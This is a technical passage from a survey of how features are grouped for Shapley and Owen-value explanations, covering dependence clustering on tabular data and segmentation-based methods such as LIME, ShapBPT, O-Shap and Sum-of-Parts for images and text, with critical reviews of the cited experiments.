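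Clustering depends more on comparing the strengths of relations than on detecting weak ones, so low statistical power is less of a problem in a table with tens of thousands of rows than in a small one. Simple grid estimates of mutual information are also too high when data are scarce, as Kinney and Atwal point out, which makes unrelated features look related.

### Merging clusters and cutting the tree

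The distance between two clusters depends on a linkage rule. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a feature in one cluster and a feature in the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

After a cut at 0.5, single linkage guarantees that features in different groups are at least 0.5 apart, which suits the aim of nearly independent groups. Complete linkage guarantees that features in the same group are at most 0.5 apart, which makes the groups easier to interpret. Average linkage, which Miroshnikov and colleagues used in their seven-variable test, guarantees neither.

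When moderate correlations form a chain, no grouping can keep all correlated neighbours together and also keep weakly correlated features apart. Suppose ten features are ordered so that neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and features $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.6^k$. With correlation distance and a cutoff of 0.5, single linkage puts all ten in one group, although the first and last have a correlation of only 0.01. Average and complete linkage stop at pairs, which separates some neighbours that are as strongly correlated as those within a pair. No cutoff produces several independent groups, because any split separates correlated neighbours.

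Blood pressure is a more realistic example. In *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (2021), Liu and Ungar found that importance in a mortality model was spread over systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure, and that grouping the three raised their relative importance. Pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic pressure. Suppose for simplicity that diastolic and pulse pressure are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Systolic pressure then has a correlation of 0.71 with each. At a cutoff of 0.5, single linkage finds the full group, but the other two rules join systolic pressure to only one of the others, depending on chance differences in the sample. An analyst who knows how pulse pressure is calculated can group all three.

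People often choose the cutoff by looking at the tree, as in the scikit-learn tutorial. Aas and colleagues automated the choice in 2019 with the Kelley–Gardner–Sutcliffe penalty, which weighs the spread within clusters against the number of clusters. This makes the choice repeatable, but the penalty doesn't measure whether the groups are independent. Jullum and colleagues suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

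### The credit-default experiment

Miroshnikov and colleagues tried the whole procedure on the credit card data in 2021. After removing sex, marital status and age, they had 20 features, and they trained a CatBoost model on 27,000 clients to predict default. They cut the MIC tree at 0.49, which left 12 groups:

- the six monthly bills
- three pairs of repayment records from consecutive months, which show whether the client was late
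- eight single features, namely the credit limit, education and the six monthly payments

Someone grouping by meaning would probably have put all six repayment records together, and all six payments.

In this grouping, the six bills together outranked the credit limit, although no single bill did. The researchers also measured the MIC between each attribution and the model's score. The MIC for the group of bills was about the average of the MICs for the individual bills. So a single bill's attribution can be small because the attribution is split among the bills, yet still be strongly related to the score.

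The second model in this experiment, from a standard gradient boosting program, predicted about as well as the first on 3,000 other clients. (Their areas under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a score separates defaulters from the rest, were 0.801 and 0.795.) The four groupings for comparing the two models came from these cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 14 |
| 0.49 | 12 |
| 0.62 | 10 |
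| 0.77 | 6 |

(The paper gives 15 groups for the first cutoff, but six merges of 20 features leave 14.)

Grouping narrowed the gap between the models' attributions at every cutoff. With six groups, the gap was about the same size as the gap between their predictions.

Some of this improvement would happen with any grouping. If all the features merge into one group, its attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction, so the gap between the attributions can't exceed the gap between the predictions. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the improvement comes from grouping by dependence, but the paper doesn't include one.

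The tree also has no obvious place to cut. At a cutoff of 0.49, the six bills formed the only group with four or more features. At 0.46, one group had exactly four features. Groups can only grow as the cutoff rises, so those four must be bills. Lowering the cutoff by just 0.03 would have split the group that outranked the credit limit.

### Clustering in the SHAP library

The SHAP library can arrange features in a tree by how well they replace each other in predicting the outcome. The guide to SHAP's *bar plot* calls two features redundant if a model could use either one and be equally accurate. To measure redundancy, the library trains XGBoost models on pairs of features and compares their losses, which gives a distance from about 0 for redundant features to 1 for independent ones. In census data on income, the default cutoff of 0.5 groups only two features, marital status and the person's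 relationship to the rest of the household.

This distance helps find features that can replace each other, but it doesn't ensure that groups are independent. In the suppressor example, where $x_1 = z + d$, $x_2 = d$ and the outcome is $z$, the two features have a correlation of 0.71. But $x_2$ alone can't predict $z$, so the features aren't redundant. If they end up in separate groups, the marginal calculation will combine values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from different rows.

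Passing the tree to the bar plot changes only how the plot arranges and joins the bars. To change the attributions, the analyst has to supply the tree when computing them. The partition explainer then uses the whole tree, without a cutoff. It divides the credit between the two branches at the top, divides each branch's share between its own two branches, and continues down to single features. The results are Owen values for nested groups. SHAP fills in absent features from background rows, so this is a marginal calculation and can still produce unrealistic rows when it separates dependent features.

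The shape of the tree determines how much computation attribution takes. To credit a feature, the program must consider every combination of present and absent branches among those that split off on the way down to it. In a balanced tree of 16 features, four branches split off, so there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations per feature and 256 in all. If the tree adds one feature at a time, the deepest features have $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ combinations each. SHAP's running time is guaranteed to grow with the square of the number of features only for balanced trees. Single linkage, the default in SHAP's clustering function, tends to produce lopsided trees.

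When SHAP's Partition explainer has too few model runs to reach the bottom of the tree, it shares a cluster's credit among the features inside. The *Partition explainer* guide warns that this can be undesirable for tabular data and suggests the exact and permutation explainers, which can follow the same tree down to individual features. With unlimited runs, all three give the same answer.

Two of the library's distance settings can also be misleading. For tabular data, the explainer defaults to SciPy's correlation distance, $1 - r$, without an absolute value, so two features with a correlation of −0.95 are 1.95 apart, further than unrelated features. The separate clustering function uses cosine distance, which doesn't subtract the means, if it receives no outcome. Two independent features with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 are only 0.01 apart under this distance, so they look like near-duplicates.

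Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) likewise argue in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that Owen values depend critically on how the groups are defined. They designed their hierarchy mainly for images, but it gave more accurate attributions than other SHAP variants in tests that also included tabular data.

### Grouping by interaction in the model

Sivill and Flach proposed a different criterion in 2023. Their method, Shapley Sets, groups features whose effects don't simply add up. With $v(\varnothing) = 0$, two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if

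$$v(A \cup B) - v(B) \ne v(A).$$

The algorithm tests the first feature against all the others at once. If it finds an interaction, it splits the others in half and tests each half, continuing until it has identified the individual features that interact with the first. It adds these to the first feature's group, then repeats the process with the next unassigned feature. The number of tests grows roughly as $n \log n$ for $n$ features. Each group's attribution is the value of $v$ for that group, with no averaging over orders.

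For the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), the ordinary Shapley value of each feature is 1. Shapley Sets instead assigns 1 to $X_1$ and 2 to the pair $\{X_2, X_3\}$. In the lender example with independent features, the missed payment and the high debts interact, so Shapley Sets assigns all 45 points to them jointly.

With the marginal value function, these groups do not reflect dependence in the data. In the sensor model $0.5(x_1 + \dots + x_6) + x_7$, no features interact, so the six near-copies remain separate and each gets a small attribution. Clustering by dependence would join the copies but separate $X_2$ and $X_3$ in the other model because they are independent. With the conditional value function, the groups found by Shapley Sets can reflect both interaction and dependence. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski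 and colleagues, 2021) instead separates the two, splitting the contributions of each pair of features into synergy, redundancy and independence.

Sivill and Flach tested the conditional version on an XGBoost model of a linear formula with two dependent features. Adding an exact copy of one of them raised the average error of conditional Shapley values from 0.073 to 0.150, while the error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074. Grouping has an advantage in this test because a group's total attribution doesn't depend on how it is divided among the features in the group.

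A group can also become too large to explain anything. In the model $X_1X_2X_3$, all three features interact and receive a single attribution, as Sivill and Flach acknowledge. The groups also depend on the scale of the output. A logistic regression has no interactions when the output is the log odds, but every pair of features it uses interacts when the output is a probability. Large networks and boosted trees usually contain many slight interactions, so the groups depend on how large an interaction must be to count. Sivill and Flach found that the conditional version's groups varied widely with this threshold.

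### Dependence among three features

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent binary features, each equal to 1 half of the time, and let $x_3$ be their XOR, which is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the features are independent, but together they determine the third. All three pairwise distances are 1 under both MIC and correlation, so clustering leaves the features separate at any cutoff below 1.

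The marginal and conditional attributions of these "independent" groups then disagree. For example, the model $f = x_3$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$ has an output ½ above the average. The marginal attributions are 0, 0 and ½. Under the conditional function, knowing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together also determines the output, so the attributions are 1/12, 1/12 and ⅓. The theorem about independent groups requires joint independence, which pairwise checks can't establish.

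Shapley Sets also has trouble with this example. With the conditional function and the columns in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the algorithm finds no interaction, because $x_3$ already reveals the output in each test. It gives the features 0, 0 and ½. If $x_3$ is the first column, it sets $x_3$ aside with ½ and then finds that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, so that pair also receives ½ and the total is 1 instead of ½.

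Multi-information, a generalisation of mutual information to three or more variables, detects the relation. It equals 1 bit here, because the three features have 1 bit of uncertainty each but only 2 bits together. However, checking every triple means 1,140 calculations for 20 features and 161,700 for 100, and would still miss relations that appear only among four or more features.

A check that takes less computation is to build artificial rows by drawing each proposed group's values from a different real row, then train a classifier to tell these from real rows. In the XOR example, half of the artificial rows are impossible, so a decision tree could learn to recognise them. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the groups are probably close to independent.

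### Would another sample give the same groups?

Sampling error alone can change the groups. Suppose two features have a true correlation of 0.5 and the analyst has 100 rows. Estimates will mostly fall between 0.34 and 0.63, so at a cutoff of 0.5 the pair is about as likely to merge as not. A pair with a true correlation of 0.6 fails to merge about 8% of the time. With ten such pairs that vary independently, there is a 56% chance that at least one fails to merge. More rows reduce this error, but a pair whose true correlation is exactly at the cutoff remains about as likely to merge as not, even in a very large table. Outcome-based distances also vary because they come from trained models.

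An analyst can measure how stable the groups are by resampling the rows with replacement many times, rebuilding the clustering tree each time, and counting how often each pair of features ends up in the same group. Pairs that are together in nearly every sample can safely share a group. If a pair is together only half the time, the analyst can show the results with the pair grouped and with it separated, or use knowledge of the features to decide.

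The same variation can defeat the purpose of grouping when a lender retrains its model. If the software also rebuilds the tree, a bill may move to another group, and the attributions can change even if the predictions stay the same. Keeping the groups fixed between retrainings avoids this, but someone still has to check whether the relations between the features have changed.

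## How are groups chosen for images, text and other data without meaningful single features?

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. If a dog covers a fifth of it and raises the classifier's score by 0.9, the dog's pixels receive an average attribution of about 0.00009 each. Turning one of them grey barely changes the score, because its neighbours have nearly the same colour. A reader who sees only one pixel also can't tell what it depicts or where in the image it came from, as *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) points out. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about tokens, the words or word fragments that language models read.

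Single features also describe joint effects poorly. *Sum-of-Parts* gives the example of a product of several yes/no features that all equal 1. With 20 features, setting any one or all of them to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. If each feature gets an attribution of 1, the attributions correctly predict the effect of deleting any one feature, but they add up to 20 instead of 1. If each gets 0.05, the total is correct, but each attribution predicts only a twentieth of the effect of deleting that feature. A single group of all 20 features with an attribution of 1 correctly predicts both the total and the effect of deleting the group.

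The paper finds that the smallest possible error for single-feature attributions, summed over all deletions, grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially, so the average error can still be small. Attributing 0.1 to each of the 20 features gives an average error of only 0.18.

### One classifier, several segmentations

LIME has to divide an image into patches, called superpixels, before it estimates attributions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this step matters. The team trained one neural network to sort scanned documents into 16 types, then used different segmentations to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms.

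Two of these were standard methods for photographs. Quickshift links pixels that are close in colour and position, and SLIC clusters pixels into compact patches by the same two criteria. The others used a grid, or boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing.

| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Fit of LIME's linear model ($R^2$) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
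| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between LIME runs that hide different random sets of regions. The insertion score is the network's average score for the predicted type as regions are added to a blank page, from most to least important, so higher is better. The deletion score is the same average as regions are removed in that order, so lower is better.

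Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments should follow document structure, but the most repeatable segmentation was the plain grid, which ignores what is on the page. The grid has only 16 regions, so LIME has fewer numbers to estimate from the same sample. Making the background a single region cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, probably because hiding that region turns most of the page black.

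The network used identification codes printed on the pages as a shortcut, a known problem with this dataset. Segments that followed the text revealed the shortcut, while superpixels often obscured it.

In 2019, Schallner and colleagues found a similar effect with a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. They compared LIME's top region with an area that a person had marked, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The average IoU was 0.52 with LIME's default Quickshift settings, 0.89 with tuned settings, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. They had tuned every method except the default to raise this score, so the comparison shows that segmentation affects LIME's explanations but not which method best reflects the network. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw the segments, and reports that automatic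 segmentation does worse when features are noisy or partly covered.

### Splitting an image step by step

LIME's patches are fixed, so if one contains both a dog's ear and part of the sky, sampling can't separate the two. A partition tree avoids this problem because a program can start with large regions and split the ones that matter.

The SHAP library builds its tree for images without using their content. It cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts each half in the same way, down to single pixels. It then computes Owen values down the tree, as it does for tables.

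Each split takes two model runs but leaves four cases to refine later: each half, with the other half hidden or visible. Expanding a balanced tree to depth $d$ therefore takes

$$\tfrac23\,(4^d - 1)$$

runs, or 682 for 32 regions and about 700,000 for 1,024. With a budget of 1,000 runs, the program can refine only a few areas, and rectangular cuts may slice through an object many times before they isolate it. An analyst can build the tree from SLIC superpixels instead, but these may join a brown dog to a brown sofa.

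Most of these methods cover a region with grey, black or an average colour, rather than filling it with values drawn from the marginal or conditional distribution. The theorem about independent groups also doesn't apply, because regions of a photograph depend on each other. For example, sky on the left makes sky on the right more likely.

### ShapBPT: a tree built from colours

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the image itself and then use it to explain an existing model:

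1. Treat every pixel as a region.
2. For each pair of adjacent regions, calculate the distance $C \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{P}$. Here $A$ and $P$ are the area and perimeter of the combined region. $C$ measures its range of colour: for each colour channel, take the difference between the highest and lowest values, square it, and add up the squares.
3. Merge the closest pair and update the distances. Repeat until one region covers the image.
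4. Starting from the top of the tree, split the regions with the largest attributions until the budget of model runs is used up.

In a grey image, two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 104 are at distance $16 \times 2 \times \sqrt6$, or about 78. The distance is about 24,800 between two adjacent 10 by 10 squares with the same range of brightness, and about 31,400 between two pixels on either side of an edge, with brightness 100 and 180. The squares therefore merge before the two pixels across the edge do, so the tree tends to keep objects with clear edges in one piece.

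Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven tasks, including classifying ImageNet photographs, detecting objects in street and household scenes, locating facial features and finding defects in hazelnuts. They compared it with SHAP's rectangular tree and LIME, using the same budgets of 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs, and with several gradient methods. Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT had the best insertion, deletion and IoU scores, and it beat most competitors with just 100 runs. On one standard ImageNet network, however, the rectangular tree had a slightly better insertion score, and GradCAM, a gradient method that produces blurry heatmaps, had similar IoU scores.

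The tree depends most on the colour term. In a test on 100 images, dropping that term lowered the best IoU by 24%, compared with 4% for the perimeter term.

Twenty graduate students also each ranked heatmaps for four images by how helpful they seemed. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, GradCAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular tree in 6%. The difference between ShapBPT and GradCAM was not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.079$). The students had no way to know which heatmap was correct, so they may simply have preferred crisp outlines.

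This calculation can't directly use the output of more advanced segmentation software, because it needs regions that nest in a tree. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects, produces masks that can overlap and don't form a tree. *H-SPAM* (2026) describes superpixels that nest perfectly across scales, which would meet the requirement.

### O-Shap: a tree that depends on the model

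Zhou and colleagues also explain an existing model, but they use its outputs to build the tree. They require what they call the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property, which means that if the model recognises a category in a segment, it must also recognise that category in every segment of the tree that contains it. Rectangular cuts can violate this. A rectangle may show a dog's face clearly, while the next larger one adds so much clutter that the model no longer recognises a dog. SLIC can fail similarly because patches of similar colour may belong to different things.

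O-Shap first finds sharp changes in brightness and uses these edges to outline small segments. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image masked by an average value, and merges neighbours $G_i$ and $G_j$ that have a small difference in score:

$$w_{ij} = |f(G_i) - f(G_j)|.$$

It repeats this until one segment covers the image, usually after four or five levels, and computes Owen values on the resulting tree.

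The paper's proof that such trees have the $\mathcal{T}$-property has a gap. It assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which isn't generally true for neural networks. Suppose a model detects photographs with exactly one dog. Two segments that each contain one dog both score high, so O-Shap merges them, but the merged segment scores low. The last merges must also join whatever segments remain, however different their scores.

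The main test used a ResNet50 network and ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects:

| Method | IoU with the object | Agreement with a box around it | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.278 | 0.615 | 3.65 |
| h-SHAP (fixed hierarchy) | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.365 | 1.25 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.130 | 0.373 | 5.80 |
| Occlusion (hides one area at a time) | 0.179 | 0.402 | 88.14 |
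| O-Shap | 0.338 | 0.471 | 2.52 |

O-Shap had the best IoU but came third on agreement with the box. The table leaves out the comparison that matters most for the paper's argument, between O-Shap and the rectangular and SLIC trees. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison only with heatmaps, so the scores don't measure how much the new segmentation contributed.

When the images grew from 32 to 256 pixels on each side, SHAP's running time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds and O-Shap's rose about tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds. These measurements contradict the paper's claim that SHAP's running time grows exponentially with image size and O-Shap's grows much more slowly. O-Shap was still faster at every size tested with this network.

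The evidence for O-Shap on tables is limited. On census data, the correlations between its attributions were closer to the correlations between the features than SHAP's were. That doesn't mean its attributions are more accurate, because if the model ignores one of two correlated features, their attributions needn't be correlated. Tables also have no equivalent of edge detection, and the paper doesn't explain how it grouped the columns.

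### Sum-of-Parts: a model that predicts from groups

*Sum-of-Parts* replaces the model instead of explaining it. The new model, SOP, contains a trained network, called the backbone, and works in three steps:

1. A generator network examines the whole input and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the features. The groups can overlap. In photographs, the features are patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
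2. The backbone makes a prediction from each group alone, with everything else set to zero.
3. A selector network gives each group a weight, often zero, and SOP adds up the weighted predictions.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for a group's mask, $h$ for the backbone and $c_i$ for the weights,

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, h(g_i \odot x).$$

Training changes the generator and the selector but not the backbone. It uses only the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the groups by hand. If two groups score 5 and 2 for "dog" and have weights 0.6 and 0.4, the output is 3.8. The first group contributes 3 and the second 0.8. These contributions are exact, but they don't explain how the backbone turned a group into a score of 5 or why the generator chose those groups.

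The paper tested SOP on ImageNet photographs, on simulated maps of matter in the universe, and on MultiRC, a task in which a model reads a passage and judges whether an answer to a question is correct. For comparison, it gave the backbone only the 20% of features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. FRESH, an earlier method, uses the network's attention scores to select a single group.

| Model | Image error | IoU with object | Map error (mean squared) | Text error | IoU with marked evidence |
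|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, full input | 9.7% | – | 0.009 | 31.8% | – |
| SOP | 26.7% | 0.63 | 0.025 | 36.6% | 0.18 |
| SHAP, top 20% | 30.6% | 0.39 | 0.028 | 45.5% | 0.14 |
| LIME, top 20% | 32.7% | 0.36 | 0.049 | 47.5% | 0.18 |
| FRESH | 53.7% | 0.46 | – | 38.6% | 0.18 |

SOP had an advantage because it was trained for the task and could combine several groups. It still made almost three times as many errors on photographs as the backbone did with the full input. A hospital that already uses the backbone would have to accept this loss of accuracy to use SOP, and SOP's groups may not be the ones the backbone relies on when given the full input. The case for learned groups is weaker on text, because selecting the top 20% of tokens with RISE gave the same error as SOP, and LIME's tokens matched the marked evidence as well as SOP's did.

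Each prediction takes 20 runs of the backbone. On photographs, accuracy levelled off at five groups, so an analyst could cut the computation to about a quarter. Training on ImageNet took up to a day.

Because the generator receives the whole input, it could encode the answer in the shape of the groups. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict an image's class from the masks alone. A convolutional network was right 0.10% of the time on SOP's masks, which is chance level with 1,000 classes, and 13.4% of the time on the masks of one gradient method. But a linear classifier reached 2.62% on SOP's masks, so the groups do leak a little information, contrary to the paper's conclusion that they leak none.

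### Groups of genes

For gene readings, biologists have already proposed groups, but these overlap. In 2021, Chen and colleagues applied DeepSHAP to two existing networks, one that detects Alzheimer's disease and one that predicts breast tumour stage. They added up the attributions of the genes in each known pathway, then rescaled the totals to correct for genes that belong to several pathways. They kept a separate remainder for genes in no pathway.

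Several of the top pathways had appeared in earlier research on the same two diseases, including purine metabolism for both. This is weak support, because the researchers looked for matching studies after seeing the results and didn't test the pathways against random groups of genes. The pathway totals are also unstable because they add up unstable single-gene attributions. If two correlated genes belong to different pathways, retraining can move credit from one pathway to the other.

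### What deletion and insertion scores measure

Deletion and insertion tests run a model on images with some regions hidden. If the score drops when a region is hidden, the region may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar black shape. The tests can also fill hidden regions the same way the attribution method does. In ShapBPT's tests, for example, the insertion score averages the same value function that the attributions divide among regions. A high score then means that the method ranked the regions well under that function, even if grey patches make the function a poor guide to real images. Rashid and colleagues fairly describe these scores as a check of consistency with the model's own behaviour.

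*Sum-of-Parts* addresses the concern about unfamiliar inputs by citing work from 2022 on vision transformers, the type of network it uses for photographs. These mostly kept their predictions when parts of an image were blacked out, while an older type of network was affected more. The paper also repeats its tests with random colours from the image instead of black, and SOP still comes first. The change of filler made a large difference to other methods. The deletion score of BagNet, a model that adds up predictions from fixed patches, fell from 0.595 to 0.228, an improvement that moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to second place.

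The paper also argues that deletion scores favour models that rely on few features. Suppose a photograph contains several flowers. If a model relies only on the flower in one corner, removing that flower destroys the prediction. If a model uses all of them, removing one weakens the prediction only slightly, although the explanation may be just as accurate. SOP had the worst deletion score on text, 0.949, and the best insertion score. The argument is sound, so deletion scores can't be used to compare explanations of different models fairly.

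### Do segments that people recognise matter to the model?

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A heatmap that correctly highlights the water would then get an IoU of almost zero, while a wrong one that outlines the boat would get a perfect score. Models rely on backgrounds in practice. In SOP's groups, objects made up 64.9% of the content when the prediction was correct and 57.3% when it was wrong.

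A method that traces visible edges will tend to match human outlines whatever the model uses, so comparing methods against areas people mark can be biased even when every method faces the same test. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the marked areas, but argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because the test is the same for every method.

A better test of ShapBPT uses an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The correct attributions are therefore known, since every pixel of the object should get the same credit and the background should get none. ShapBPT beat the rectangular tree at every number of model runs tested, and the rectangular tree needed far more runs to reach similar scores. This shows that ShapBPT finds an outlined object quickly, but not how well it would work with a model that relies on a texture or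 on part of the background.

Jin and colleagues take a different approach with FIX, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether groups make sense to experts, without asking whether a model uses them. It has six datasets: surgery images, chest X-rays, maps of matter in the universe, measurements of stars and other objects over time, and two collections of text. For each feature, FIX averages the quality of all the groups that contain it, counting a feature in no group as zero, and then averages over the $d$ features:

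$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{|G[i]|} \sum_{g \in G[i]} \text{quality}(g),$$

where $G[i]$ is the set of groups that contain feature $i$. For surgery images, a group's quality is its best IoU with a structure that surgeons have marked, such as the liver or gallbladder. *T-FIX* (2025) takes up the same question for explanations written in words.

On the surgery images, SAM scored 0.36, Quickshift 0.27 and square patches 0.03. A single group containing the whole image scored 0.46, although a surgeon would learn nothing from it. It scored well because each pixel's score was the share of the image covered by the largest marked structure, which averaged about 46%. On chest X-rays, where the structures are smaller, Quickshift scored highest, at 0.34, and the whole image scored 0.22.

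Single words scored 0.69 on a politeness dataset, compared with 0.64 for phrases and 0.61 for sentences, but the scoring formula guarantees this order. It scores a group by the average similarity of its words to one category of polite or rude language, such as apologies, using whichever category fits best. A single word is always matched to its own best category, while all the words in a phrase are matched to the same one. No division of a text into separate groups can therefore beat single words on this measure, so the results don't contradict the idea that single words are poor units, and they can't show whether phrases would explain a model better.
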